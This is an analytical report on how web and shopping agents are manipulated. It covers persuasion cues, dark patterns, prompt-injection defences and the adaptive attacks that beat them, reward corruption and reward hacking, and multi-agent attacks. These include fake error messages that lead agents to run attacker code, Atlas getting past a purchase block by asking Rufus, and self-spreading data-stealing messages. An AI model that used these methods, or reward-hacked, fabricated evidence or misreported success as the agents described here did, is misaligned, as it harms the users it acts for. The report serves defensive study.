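Those two experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six later ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study ran 3,600 agents through an online grocery store copied from an earlier experiment on people. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. The page favoured one product for half of the agents and the other for the rest, so if it had no influence, agents would choose the favoured product 50% of the time.

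Preselecting a product raised its share to 92% with the models' reasoning switched off and 86% with it set high. A label saying the product had the highest customer satisfaction raised its share to 96% without reasoning and 98% with it. More reasoning made agents somewhat less likely to accept a default but slightly more likely to follow the label.

These percentages don't show how strong the cues are, because even a tiny cue can decide between two nearly equal options, such as two similar cartons of milk. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured each cue's strength in money. They offered an agent two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time.

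GPT-4o, an older model used as the reference, chose the product with the sentence "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time when prices were equal. That advantage disappeared once the product cost 1.6% more. A claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product offset a 12.9% higher price, or about $100 on a $780 laptop. A recommendation from audio experts offset 19.8% for headphones, but the same sentence offset only 1.9% for a coffee machine, so the model was responding to more than an authoritative tone.

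In the most troubling result, GPT-4o tolerated a price 22.3% higher for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for headphones that 1 in 10 buyers returns, although both descriptions state the same fact. Llama 3.3 70B showed no such preference, so a seller can't assume that a trick that works on one model will work on another.

These results don't show how often the user ends up with the wrong product, because none of these shoppers had said what they wanted. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a request with exactly one best answer, such as the cheapest product that meets certain requirements. They built nine marketplaces, each in two versions with the same products and prices. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common commercial techniques, including sponsored placement, rankings that bury some products, countdowns, badges, preselected extras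 and drip pricing, where part of the cost appears only late in the purchase.

Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the other. The strongest model in that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. When Li and colleagues switched on one technique at a time in their general store, sponsored placement lowered this model's rate the most, from 100% to 63.3%. They also moved a single inferior product into a sponsored slot. When it was in its normal place, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48, an increase that the extra views can't explain.

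With a catalogue of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found the best one in 90% of neutral runs but in none of 50 runs on the steered site. In all 50, the agent stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product.

The 17.3% figure probably overstates the danger in ordinary shopping. Li and colleagues designed the site so that it never promoted the best product, whereas a real shop sometimes will. The drop still shows that agents that can find the best product often fail to choose it when the page promotes others.

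Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 51.7% to 90.0% in the smaller general store. This seems at odds with the grocery experiment, where reasoning made agents follow the satisfaction label more. The likely explanation is that the agents in *CAVEAT* had a stated goal to check products against, while the grocery agents had only the label. Li and colleagues also wrote a harness that makes the agent establish the user's objective before browsing and check its decision against that objective before paying. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0% to 80% on the large catalogue. A smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored only 4.2% with the same harness on an easier set of tasks, so the harness works only if the model can follow its procedure.

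Some of these techniques overlap with dark patterns, which are interfaces that trick people into doing things they didn't intend. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) lists unwanted subscriptions and lost privacy among their effects on human users. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks containing dark patterns, 100 of them from real websites. The patterns steered agents to the bad outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for humans.

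### Where does advertising end and attack begin?

One view is that most of this is still just advertising, and that it becomes an attack when the seller lies. Buecheler and colleagues take this view of their own work, where they treat every cue as a true statement about the product. The fake credentials in *Magentic Marketplace* would be an attack, unlike an honestly awarded badge. Li and colleagues instead define an attack by its purpose. An attacker deliberately tries to compromise the agent, whereas a marketplace can work as designed and still favour products that are worse for the user.

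The other answer is that a page counts as an attack whenever someone designs it to make an agent choose against its principal's interests, even if every word is true. A good argument for this view is that a person who sees a "best-seller" badge can discount it, but a person who delegated the purchase may never see it. The seller can also test thousands of wordings on the same model that will later read the page, which a salesperson can't do with a human customer.

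The problem with the second answer is that all good advertising changes choices. If a truthful description counts as an attack because a model gives it too much weight, the shop becomes responsible for a defect in somebody else's agent.

The two tests seem best used for different purposes. Truthfulness suits regulators, because they can check it and sellers can know in advance what a truthfulness rule forbids. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a payment card needs to know what the agent buys on a page that tries to steer it, compared with a neutral page, and the seller's honesty doesn't show that.

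### How a page could corrupt a reward

When developers train a web agent by reinforcement learning, an automatic judge often scores the agent using a record of its actions and the pages it received. The judge may be a program that checks, for example, whether an order exists in a shop's database, or a second language model that reads the record and decides whether the agent succeeded.

A hostile page can fake the evidence in that record. In an invented example, an agent tries eight times to order a laptop. Two attempts produce real orders, five fail, and one ends at a shop that displays an order confirmation without creating an order. A judge that relies on the final page gives three attempts a score of 1 and the rest 0. One common training method compares each score with the group's average, here 0.375, so the fake order gets +0.625, the same as each real order. With correct scoring, the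 average would have been 0.25 and the fake order would have got −0.25. The false confirmation therefore trains the agent to use the shop when it should have learned to avoid it.

The page could also include text meant to make the judge record a success. This is indirect prompt injection aimed at the judge instead of the agent. The agent might ignore the text and still receive the wrong score, because the judge reads the same page.

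A program that checks a database the page can't alter would resist both tricks. Developers can easily run this check on a copy of a website that they control. On the live web, they usually can't query the website's order records, and a card statement shows only that money left the account.

### Reward hacking needs no outsider

An agent can exploit the same kind of judge through reward hacking, without a hostile page. If the judge accepts any page containing the words "thank you for your order", the agent might learn to open an old confirmation page instead of buying anything. An agent that searches for a test's scorer is also reward hacking.

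A better judge helps against both problems, but an attacker makes the job harder because they can respond with a new page after a developer closes a loophole in the scorer. The two problems can also combine when an attacker puts up a fake confirmation page, since training may then favour whatever actions lead to it.

A score can also mislead without being falsified. In *CAVEAT*, a program compares each purchase with the one correct product, so it caught all 50 failures on the large catalogue, even though each of those runs ended with an order that met the user's basic requirements. A judge that checked only whether the agent had bought a suitable product would have passed all 50, and training on those scores would have rewarded the agent for stopping at the first page. In this way, the behaviour caused by choice manipulation could become a habit of the model.

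### What the evidence supports

There is much less evidence that web pages can corrupt an agent's reward than that they can manipulate its choices. People have already tried to influence automatic judges, as in Unit 42's case of an injection aimed at an AI advert reviewer. But that reviewer decided whether to accept an advert, and its decision wasn't used to train a shopping agent.

Training records also appear to affect how a model shops. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B further on records of careful shopping, the rate at which it made the best purchase under their harness rose from 4.2% to 22.9%. Records of poor shopping that received good scores could plausibly push a model the other way, but the experiment didn't test that.

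Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and concluded that no surveyed benchmark covers attacks that persist across sessions or are embedded in training data or a model's weights. This is a little too strong, since the survey describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of eight ways to plant hidden behaviour in a language model. Such behaviour is related to reward corruption, but the benchmark doesn't show that a web page can fool the judge of a shopping task.

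None of these works trained a web agent on hostile pages and then measured what it bought. The claim that a shop could teach the next model to prefer that shop is therefore a plausible inference from how training works. It is still unclear how many fake confirmations the shop would need and how many would get past a developer's checks on the training records.

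## Can models be trained to ignore injected instructions?

Training can also make a model more likely to ignore injected instructions, if the developer shows it pages that contain them and rewards it for carrying on with the user's task. Developers usually add measures that take fewer resources, such as marking text from third parties or having a separate classifier screen it. On the best models, these defences now stop most attacks that testers try, but they haven't made any model immune, and there is a serious argument that they can't.

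### Four defences and what each one assumes

Many developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions. The developer's instructions usually come first, then the user's, while web pages and tool results have no authority. The training examples contain conflicts, such as a user asking for a summary of a page that tells the model to do something else, and training makes the model more likely to obey the higher-ranked source. This assumes that the model can tell where each piece of text came from and that the conflict is visible. Task-aligned injections hide the conflict by appearing to be part of the user's task, for example as a fake checkout step.

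Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports figures that OpenAI published in October 2026. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% against indirect injection, so it failed nearly 300 times as often on indirect attacks. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two tests may differ in difficulty.

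StruQ and SecAlign train models specifically to resist injection. Both separate the user's request from the data in the model's input. StruQ fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) on examples with an instruction planted in the data, where the target output is the answer to the user's request. SecAlign trains on pairs of answers, one that does the user's task and one that follows the injection, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Both methods rely on later attacks resembling the training examples, and on the data never containing an instruction the agent ought to follow.

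In spotlighting, which needs no training, the harness puts special markers around text to show how far the model should trust it. Microsoft uses this to isolate untrusted input, alongside a classifier called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. It assumes that injections succeed because the model loses track of the user's task, so it doesn't help much when the injection poses as part of that task.

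A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming text, or the agent's output, and blocks whatever it scores as an attack. A developer can add one without changing the main model. It works only if injections look different from ordinary text, and it blocks some harmless pages.

### From one attempt to a hundred

An attack success rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can usually try again. If a single attempt works with probability p, and attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore works with probability

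1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. An attacker may get those 100 attempts from a single comment on a busy page, since each agent that reads it is another attempt.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pages and the laptop buyer's agent reads 50 pages while comparing models, the classifier will needlessly interrupt about 39% of errands. A stricter classifier would interrupt even more, so a developer can't just keep tightening it until no injected instructions get through.

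Real attempts aren't independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten, which is close, but 99% for a hundred. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard, so attackers soon run out of easy ones.

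A single average failure rate misleads partly because it hides how failures are spread across scenarios. Two hypothetical models could each fail to resist 1% of injection attempts. If one fails 1% of the time in every scenario, an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed in any of them. If the other fails every time in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest, retrying in the same scenario doesn't help, but anyone who finds the vulnerable scenario can hijack every agent that encounters it.

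An average attack success rate also hides how much the risk varies with the kind of work an agent does. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the developer publishes its tests of the model. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

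Success rates also depend on whether they count attacks or environments. Anthropic tested browser use by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The older safeguards barely changed that rate (7.6%), while improved ones cut it to 1.4%. These percentages are shares of all attacks. The chance that an attacker succeeded at least once in a given environment was no lower and probably much higher.

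Most of these tests also cover only a single session. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that uses only ordinary queries to plant false entries in an agent's memory, and it succeeded 98.2% of the time. A low attack success rate on a single-session test is little evidence that an agent can resist this kind of attack.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Early tests of these defences mostly replayed a fixed collection of known attacks. Many used AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that plants injections in the tool results of everyday agent tasks.

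Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, each with a method chosen to suit it. Some of the defences were designed to stop injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks all repeat the same steps. A program proposes candidate attacks, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to produce the next batch. In one version, they train an attacking model by rewarding it for success. In another, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising candidates. The researchers also ran an online competition in which over 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

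Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the majority had originally reported success rates near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested. Three of the four classifiers let through more than 90% of attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71%. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. It failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who did.

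People still did better than the programs. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the search method succeeded in 69%, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all.

The attacker in these tests may be unrealistically strong. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and the search attack on the classifiers received each classifier's confidence score after every try. Someone hiding instructions in a laptop review gets no such feedback from the victim's agent, but they can practise on their own copy of the product and post only the version that works. The human participants also had limited feedback, and they still got past the defences.

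Some kinds of training may still work. Nasr and colleagues point out that, in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way, and the approach that gave meaningful robustness was to generate new attacks against the model *during* its training. OpenAI now does something like this. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained by self-play, in which competing models improve by playing against each other. OpenAI uses the attacker to find weaknesses in its models and then to make them more robust. The company also says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is a good reason to stop relying on them.

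### The figures from 2026

Newer models seem much harder to hijack. Anthropic says that, among its tests of agent safety, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browser use. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card's results on Gray Swan's benchmark. The attacker's chance of success fell from 0.5% to 0.2% with one attempt, and from 5.5% to 2.0% with 15 attempts.

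Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own results for many companies' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the best and worst injection results. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a result for an open model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Published by | Source |
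|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic, July 2026 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic, July 2026 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan, December 2026 | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan, December 2026 | iAfrica |
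| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% | Gray Swan, December 2026 | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | Gray Swan, December 2026 | iAfrica |

The July and December rows probably shouldn't be compared, because Gray Swan's change log for December refers to version 2.0 of the injection benchmark. Within each group, results vary very widely between models. The risk for a shopping agent built on Nemotron is very different from the risk for one built on Gemini 4 Argon, and no general statement about how well AI agents resist injection covers both.

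Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also works closely with the companies it tests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public competition in indirect injection, come from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Gray Swan developed 12 of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model then came last on injection, so at least that partnership doesn't seem to have led to a lenient result.

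Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also reports on a public contest in November 2026, with jailbreaks and injections counted together. About 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants had any success. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, anyone who made 100 attempts would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Probably, then, most people gave up early and a skilled minority produced most of the successes. The risk to a user depends mainly on whether one of these skilled attackers targets their agent.

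In the most impressive result, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent running Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, the true failure rate would be below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. That is good but still some way from zero, and attackers look for scenarios the testers left out rather than choosing at random.

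A similar case arose in August 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its Auto Mode setting replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode against injection, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack that didn't tell the model to do anything harmful. It succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample. The earlier attack success rate of 0.00% was presumably accurate for the 720 runs, but it didn't measure what a determined person could do.

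### The argument that injection can't be eliminated

The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) suggest this may be because most defences mistakenly treat an injection as an instruction hidden among data. For example, an email asking for a travel refund might say that the head of department has already approved it. The agent should act only if the approval is real, and separating instructions from data doesn't show whether it is.

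Their alternative draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting.

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context: who is asking, who will receive the result, whose information is involved, what kind of information or action it is, and on what authority the agent acts.
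2. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these which, if it were true, would make the action appropriate.
3. At the moment of decision, the agent has no way to verify some of these claims.
4. So there can be two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the action is right, and in the other an attacker has faked the evidence.
5. An agent can only act on what it observes. It therefore takes the action with the same probability, q, in both situations.

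The agent therefore carries out the attack with probability q and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. An agent that always refuses prevents the attack but also blocks the legitimate action, while one that always complies carries out both.

The mathematics is correct and almost trivial, so the conclusion depends on premises 3 and 4. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that such a pair exists in every deployment, and that a trusted way of checking the claim would remove the problem. For example, the agent could look up the approval in the company's records, check a cryptographic signature or ask the user. They respond that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each method of checking covers only some of them. This seems right for an agent that handles a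 whole inbox unsupervised, but it's much less clear for one that only buys laptops under $900 from a list of known shops.

The argument also applies to people. A human secretary can't tell a well-forged approval from a real one, yet companies still employ secretaries. The argument rules out only a perfect defense. The agent is still worse off than the secretary, because a trick that works on one copy of the agent is likely to work on thousands.

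Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian back the argument with experiments on an email assistant. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In one version the clause claims that someone has already authorised the assistant to reply, and in the other it says only that an automated reply would be fine. They scored two classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless email. Guessing gives 0.5, and the classifiers got 0.43 and 0.59. This result is a bit less damning than it looks, because the right answer depended on what the user had asked for and the classifiers were given only the email. However, many such classifiers are also given only the email in practice.

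SecAlign did worse than no defence. When the user had asked only for a summary, the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model wrongly sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and the SecAlign version to 88.2%. The figures for the neutral emails were 49.8% and 85.1%, so false authority made little difference to either model. Both models often did more than the user had asked, and training against injected commands somehow made this worse. On a separate set of 4,300 cruder injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model.

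One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attacked another, with up to 45 emails per scenario and feedback after each. This adaptive attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unoptimised emails, most often by forging an earlier message from the user. Its best emails also worked, without changes, on Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%) and GPT-5.4 (63.3%).

This test favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker could read the assistant's instructions, which required it to act without checking with the user first. This removed the simplest way to verify a claim, so the 96.7% applies to a fully autonomous assistant and shouldn't be carried over to products that check with the user. The only harm was also an unwanted reply, and models may well be more cautious about payments.

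The same paper reports more encouraging results from a test in which a colleague's email mixed a permitted request with a forbidden one. GPT-5.4 carried out the forbidden request in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Both rates fell to zero when the user stated plainly that messages to outsiders needed approval, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%. The test involved no attacker, but it suggests that many failures come from vague instructions, which users can fix.

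### When does an attack stop paying?

A defender can accept the whole argument and still reply that security rarely requires perfection, just as shop locks are useful even though they don't stop every burglar. On this view, a defense is good enough if attacks cost more than they earn.

Suppose 10,000 agents read a page like the one Zscaler found, which asked for $3. If 5% of them pay, the attacker makes $1,500. At 0.2%, the success rate of a single attempt against Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, the attacker makes $60, which is hardly worth the effort. Lower success rates could plausibly end this kind of mass fraud, provided that most people's agents run on the more robust models.

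Layers also help because failed attempts can get the attacker caught. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the attacker permanently blocked, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, no matter how long they keep trying. A classifier that misses many attacks can therefore still be worth having, and Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend keeping classifiers to stop unsophisticated attackers. But if an attacker can open a new account after being blocked, as in a Sybil attack, the original formula applies again.

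If a model and a classifier fail independently, their failure rates can be multiplied, so a model that fails 2% of the time behind a classifier that misses 10% of attacks would fail 0.2% of the time. The failures are not independent when an attacker refines a text to get past both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still succeeded against several classifiers combined. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, though they come from different models and tests. Safeguards cut the attack success rate by more than four fifths for Opus 4.5 in the browser, but by only about a quarter for Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface after 200 attempts.

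The economic reply is weakest when the target is valuable, because better training lowers an attack's chance of success without reducing the target's value. If the contents of one executive's mailbox are worth $100,000 to a competitor, an attempt with a 0.2% chance of success is worth $200, and an email costs almost nothing to send. Writing the attack is also getting cheaper. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, a commercially available model wrote the attack, and its first email worked 61.4% of the time.

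## How does one compromised agent affect the others?

Many agents pass what they read to other agents, which may be able to do things the first one can't. The success rates in the previous section don't account for this. Suppose the laptop buyer has one agent that reads reviews and another that can use the payment card. A hostile review that misleads the first agent can then lead the second to make a payment, even though the second never loaded the page.

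### From a web page to the agent that runs code

A team of agents with a single owner usually has a coordinator, an agent that divides up the user's task and picks which agent acts next. The other agents send it results, such as the contents of a page, and status reports, such as "done" or "access denied". The coordinator uses the status reports to recover from failures. For example, if one agent can't open a file, the coordinator can have another agent try a different way.

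*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed how an attacker who controls only a web page or file can exploit this.

1. The user asks the team to look at a page, and the coordinator sends a web-reading agent that can't run code.
2. The page contains text that imitates an error message and presents running a certain program as the way around the error.
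3. The web-reading agent reports the error to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator accepts the report and tells a more powerful agent to run the program, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

The web-reading agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing authority, but the authority it misuses belongs to another agent. When text from a website reaches the coordinator through the web-reading agent, it looks like a report from a trusted agent.

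The researchers tested teams of agents built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with three ways of choosing which agent acts next. This table shows how often each team ran the attacker's program after visiting a hostile page that led it to download a file.

| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen (Magentic-One) | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
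| AutoGen (Selector) | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen (Round-Robin) | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five set-ups, although the simple averages of the three AutoGen rows are higher, at 67% to 77%. The attack worked less often on AutoGen when a single page held both the false error and the program (19–22%) or when the page was just an image of text (27–36%). On CrewAI, with GPT-4o in every role, an attack that stole personal data through a web page succeeded 27% of the time.

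Agents in the Round-Robin teams act in a fixed order, so there is no coordinator to mislead. The teams were still vulnerable because each agent sees part of what the others have done. The weakness therefore seems to come from agents trusting one another's reports, whether or not the team has a coordinator.

Refusing harmful requests didn't protect the teams much. When the user directly asked GPT-4o to run a program of this kind, it refused 72% of the time and never ran the program. Yet teams built on GPT-4o ran it in 58–90% of the attacks in the table, probably because the coordinator was handling what looked like a routine fix.

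In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, so the file-reading agent wrote one, with a comment warning that nobody should run it. The code-running agent then ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the coordinator, which ordered it to run the code.

Triedman and colleagues seem to overstate the difference between their attack and indirect prompt injection. They note that three known injection texts succeeded in at most 1% of runs against the same systems, but this mostly shows that those texts were weak. A false error message planted on a page is also an indirect prompt injection, only better disguised. However, their finding that an agent may pass on text that leads another agent to do something harmful, even if the first agent would refuse to do it, holds up.

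All four models date from 2024, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, from July 2025, reproduced the attack on a different framework, Google's Agent Development Kit, but it gives only demonstrations, without success rates.

Trail of Bits also showed that a team of agents can have all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" even if its owner divides them between agents. In one demonstration, the web-reading agent saved a planted preference from a hostile page and later read medical records. A third page then led it to hand those records to the code-running agent, which sent them to the attacker. Checking each agent's permissions separately would not have revealed this risk, because the web-reading agent couldn't run code and the code-running agent never visited the hostile pages.

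### The purchase Atlas couldn't make

One company's agent can also use another company's agent to do something it can't do itself. This happened in Zenity Labs' second demonstration on Atlas, which, like the WhatsApp attack, began with a planted comment on X. Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It then stopped at the final purchase button, which OpenAI's code prevents the agent from clicking no matter what the model outputs.

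The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get past this limit and failed. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus placed it. Rufus didn't need to be hijacked, because it had received a request from a logged-in customer's session and did what Amazon built it to do. (It also told the customer that an Xbox was on its way.)

OpenAI's hard limit on a button worked, but the user still paid because the limit didn't cover spending. OpenAI could stop Atlas from talking to Rufus, but other shops have assistants too. Amazon could require confirmation that a browser agent can't give, but it would first have to suspect that the customer might be an agent.

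This demonstration is already out of date. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp*, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in 2026, and it planned to discontinue the browser on 9 August. Amazon retired the Rufus name in May and moved the technology into Alexa for Shopping, according to Jenn Wheatley of the marketing agency Tinuiti. The same kind of attack could still work wherever one company's agent accepts requests from another's.

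### Four attacks on a live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) is the fullest account of attacks between agents with different owners. The researchers attacked an internal platform where over 100 agents each acted for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send private messages, trade and transfer money. Many had weeks of conversation history and a reputation based on other agents' votes.

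In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message framed as a game, with instructions to send back private data about its principal's wallet, then choose another agent and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. The attack used over 100 model calls, which the agents' principals paid for.

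In another attack, the attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and comment on it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted the accusation. Some agents invented supporting evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, so the damage to reputations fell on the accused agent and possibly on the agents that joined in.

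The third case was a Sybil attack. The attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names, and each contacted the same agent about an audit that didn't exist, naming the other two as auditors who could confirm it. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, and a summary of each conversation. Another victim added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions, which could affect everything it did afterwards. The attacker controlled the parties who could confirm the claim, which defeated the normally sensible step of checking with others. Some agents recognised the problem, and one replied that agreement among several accounts is not a credential.

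In the last attack, the attacker reached the target only through a go-between agent. The attacker asked the go-between to act as a welcoming partner for the target and report back on its set-up. The go-between expanded this short request into a friendly questionnaire in its own words. Over five messages, the target revealed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the go-between passed them on. A filter looking for the attacker's wording in the messages the target received would have found nothing, because the go-between had written them.

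These are case studies and don't provide attack success rates. Microsoft Research says that "many" agents complied with the false auditors and a "subset" resisted, but it doesn't give numbers or break the results down by model. Agents on an internal platform may also have had more reason to trust one another than agents on the open web. The cases do show that these attacks can work on agents with real histories and ordinary tools. The researchers also saw some agents develop protective habits that others copied, and recommend safeguards for the platform itself.

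### When does a message spread?

A simple model shows what decides whether a message like the one in the first attack dies out or takes over a network. Suppose each compromised agent forwards the message to m others, and a share c of the recipients comply, meaning that they follow the instructions and forward the message in the same way. Each compromised agent then compromises m × c others on average, and the expected number of new ones in round n is

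(m × c)^n

The attack grows if m × c is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1. Epidemiologists use the same kind of threshold for diseases.

With m = 3 and c = 0.4, each agent compromises 1.2 others on average. A single compromised agent leads to about 6 new ones in the tenth round and 38 in the twentieth, and the growth continues until there are no new agents left to reach. With m = 3 and c = 0.3, each agent compromises 0.9 others on average. The expected number of new ones falls to about 0.3 by the tenth round, and the attack compromises an average of only 10 agents in total, including the first. A modest improvement in resistance can therefore stop an epidemic even though 30% of agents still comply.

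An attack above the threshold can still die out, because the first few recipients may all refuse. With m = 3 and c = 0.4, about 56% of attacks that begin with one agent die out by chance, if the agents respond independently. But an attacker who starts with five agents in separate parts of the network has about a 95% chance that at least one of the attacks keeps spreading.

In Microsoft's first attack, each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so m was 1. All six agents complied, so m × c was also 1, and the message kept circulating without multiplying. If each agent had forwarded it to two others and every recipient had been new and compliant, the message could have reached 127 agents in six rounds, more than the 100 or so on the platform. The test stayed small because the agents were instructed to choose one recipient, so its size is little evidence that they would have resisted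 a larger outbreak.

The value of m could have been much larger for the messages that Atlas sent from the victim's WhatsApp account. Gulf News reports that the messages asked each recipient to sign up for the same newsletter, so a recipient who gave that task to a browser agent might expose their own contacts. For someone with 200 contacts, the threshold is c = 1/200, or 0.5%. Here c includes the chance that a recipient uses a browser agent and asks it to sign up, and that the attack then works. This chance could easily be below 0.5% while few people use browser agents, but it would rise as they became more common.

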